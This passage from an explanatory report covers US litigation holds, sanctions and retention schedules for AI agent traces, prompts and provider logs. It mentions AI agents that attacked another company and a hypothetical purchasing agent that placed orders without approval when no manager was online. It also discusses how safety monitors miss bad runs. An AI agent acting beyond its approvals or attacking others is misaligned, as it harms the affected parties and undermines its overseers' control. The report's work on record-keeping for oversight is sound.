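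Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a court can do when a company loses electronic evidence. It applies only if the company should have kept the material for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The most severe penalties require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The court may then presume the material was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the company.

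Suppose the manufacturer in the bracket case deletes its agent's traces after 30 days:

| What happened to the trace | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The software deleted it on day 30, and the supplier first complained on day 45. | No sanction, because there was no duty yet |
| The supplier threatened to sue on day 20, but nobody stopped the deletion. | Measures to repair any harm to the supplier's case |
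| The same, but the model's provider still has a copy. | No sanction under this rule if the supplier can get the copy |
| After the threat, a manager deleted this trace and left the others. | Probably a finding of intent, and a presumption that the trace was damaging |

A duty to keep records can begin well before anyone sues. OpenAI's duty to keep the Hugging Face transcripts probably began by 20 July 2026, when it learned that its agents had attacked another company. California sued almost four months later.

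Rule 37(b) covers disobeying a court order and doesn't require proof of intent to destroy evidence, so the publishers rely on the May 2025 order as well as the general duty to preserve evidence. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample, to find that complete logs would have shown substantial copying, and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. The last two requests go well beyond repairing a damaged sample, and under Rule 37(e) they would depend on intent.

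The duty to preserve evidence covers only material within a party's control. According to the publishers, OpenAI said it did not control the logs of companies that use the business version of ChatGPT. If a provider takes the same position on agents' logs, the customer has to preserve them, but may have only an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The customer should still preserve that copy and immediately ask the provider in writing to keep the raw trace and the decryption key.

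### Prompts as part of the record

A model's answer is also an incomplete record without the question that produced it. This is a problem when expert witnesses use AI. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 normally requires an expert hired for a case to disclose the facts or data considered in forming an opinion. If an expert asks a model the same question 30 times in different wording and keeps only the most helpful answer, the other side cannot tell how the expert arrived at it.

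GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the agents' motives in the July attack shows why the prompts matter, because different wording might have produced different numbers. Anyone who offered that classification in court should expect to disclose the prompts, the model version and the answers that the investigators rejected.

Public bodies must also create adequate records of their decisions, as well as keep the records they already have. Under the US Federal Records Act, whether a document counts as a record depends on what it is evidence of, whatever its format. An official who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in an email probably creates nothing worth archiving. But if the official asks which grant applications to reject and follows the answer, the prompt is evidence of how the agency made a decision.

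Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, defend a similar line. They warn that agencies that fail to create records of their dealings with AI "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". Under the same test, an agent's trace could be a federal record if it documented how the agency reached its decision, but thousands of routine traces would not qualify.

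Federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. An official therefore may not keep the flattering prompts and delete the rest. Private companies have no equivalent rule until they can foresee a dispute, so they need to write their own.

### What providers keep

A customer can preserve only records that exist, and the provider's terms largely determine which ones do. The retention periods below applied in late 2025 to ordinary API customers, whose own software connects to the provider's models. Providers change these terms often, so customers should check the current ones.

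| Provider | Standard period for prompts and outputs | Reasoning available to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days, to check for abuse | Summary, or an encrypted copy |
| Anthropic | 30 days, or up to two years if flagged as breaking its usage rules | Summary, with an encrypted copy |
| Google (Gemini API) | 55 days, to check for abuse | Summary, with an encrypted "thought signature" |

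These terms refer to prompts and outputs, so it is unclear whether they cover the raw trace. A provider could reasonably treat the trace as part of the output, or as an internal by-product that it may delete sooner or keep longer. A customer whose agent spends money or makes decisions about people should ask the provider to state in writing how it treats traces.

Zero data retention removes most of that uncertainty because the provider keeps almost nothing. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, when a customer's software sent encrypted reasoning back under this arrangement, OpenAI decrypted it in memory, used it for the next response and then discarded it. The customer's encrypted copy was therefore the only lasting one.

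The preservation order seems to have made such arrangements more popular. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reports that organisations were scrambling to adopt them. The order was meant to save evidence, but it may have led some companies to ensure that less would exist in future disputes. This is lawful in most cases, although US prosecutors may now ask whether the choice was reasonable for the agent's work.

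### The cost of keeping traces

Storage is a poor excuse for deleting traces. Suppose an incident involves 1,200 runs of 5 million tokens each, and each token takes up 4 bytes:

1,200 × 5,000,000 × 4 = 24,000,000,000 bytes, or about 24 gigabytes

Storing the 6 billion tokens, which take up 24 gigabytes, would cost 48 cents a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. Having a monitor read them once would cost $6,000 at $1 per million tokens, and somebody would still have to check its conclusions.

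The larger problems come from what the traces contain. A stored trace may include passwords, customers' details or a guess about somebody's health, and thieves can steal it as long as it exists. If a court orders its release, lawyers must remove private material without making the file useless. OpenAI's first attempt at this made 19 billion redactions and went badly. Old logs are also harder to use. OpenAI keeps recent chats in searchable tables for about 30 days before deleting or compressing them, so answering a question about them in the second month can take far more work.

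### Two retention schedules

Monitoring depends more on reading traces quickly than on storing them for a long time. After a monitor has read the trace of an ordinary run, the developer needs to keep it for perhaps a few weeks, in case a newly discovered problem makes it worth searching again. Traces of flagged runs are useful for longer because developers can test later monitors on them. Developers should keep samples from training, with the exact input to each grader, for as long as they keep the model and any successors trained on its output, so that they can still check whether traces were accidentally graded.

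Records need a fixed period that does not depend on what the trace says. The two purposes might lead to schedules like these, with invented periods:

| Material | For monitoring | For records |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of ordinary runs | 30 days | 3 years |
| Traces of flagged runs | 2 years | 3 years, like the rest |
| Action logs and approvals | 30 days, or 2 years for flagged runs | 3 years |
| Training samples and grader inputs | Life of the model and its successors | The same |
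| After a dispute begins | No change | All relevant deletion stops |

In the European Union, the record schedule would also have to meet the six-month minimum for high-risk systems' logs and the rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. Keeping raw traces for three years would be difficult to justify for a recruitment agent, but easier for an agent that moves large sums between companies.

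The monitoring schedule produces seriously flawed evidence. In a million runs, the hypothetical monitor flagged 80 of the 100 bad ones and about 5,000 acceptable ones. If the company keeps only flagged runs, 1.6% of the runs on file are bad, compared with 0.01% of all runs. An opponent could use the file to make the agent look about 150 times worse than it was. The company would also have deleted the 20 bad runs that the monitor missed, so it could correctly say that the monitor had caught every bad run on file.

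Keeping only flagged runs can also distort what a trace appears to mean. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the purchasing agent noted that no manager was online, then waited until morning in 950 of them and ordered without approval in the other 50. If the monitor flags only the orders, the remark is followed by an unapproved order in every surviving trace. A court might conclude that the remark was a sign of evasion, when the agent usually wrote it before correctly waiting.

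Keeping a random sample of unflagged runs corrects much of this. If the company keeps 1% of them, each can be counted as 100 runs in later calculations. The sample would include about nine or ten of the 950 runs in which the agent waited, enough to show that waiting was common. It would be much less useful for finding rare failures, with about an 18% chance of including any of the 20 missed bad runs. A 10% sample would raise that chance to about 88%.

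A reasonable compromise for many agents would be to keep every action log and approval for the full record period and every raw trace for a month or two. After that, the company would keep only the flagged traces and a random sample. A salted hash of each deleted trace could stay in the log. The company would lose the reasoning behind most old runs, but it could explain to a court how it chose which traces to keep.

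The compromise works only if companies can stop deletion quickly. Maatman and colleagues advise them to build controls that can pause or separate deletion by user, region or product. If the supplier threatens to sue on day 20, the manufacturer should freeze every trace it still has from that purchasing agent, including the unflagged ones. If it saved only the trace of the bracket order, nobody could check whether the agent usually behaved that way.
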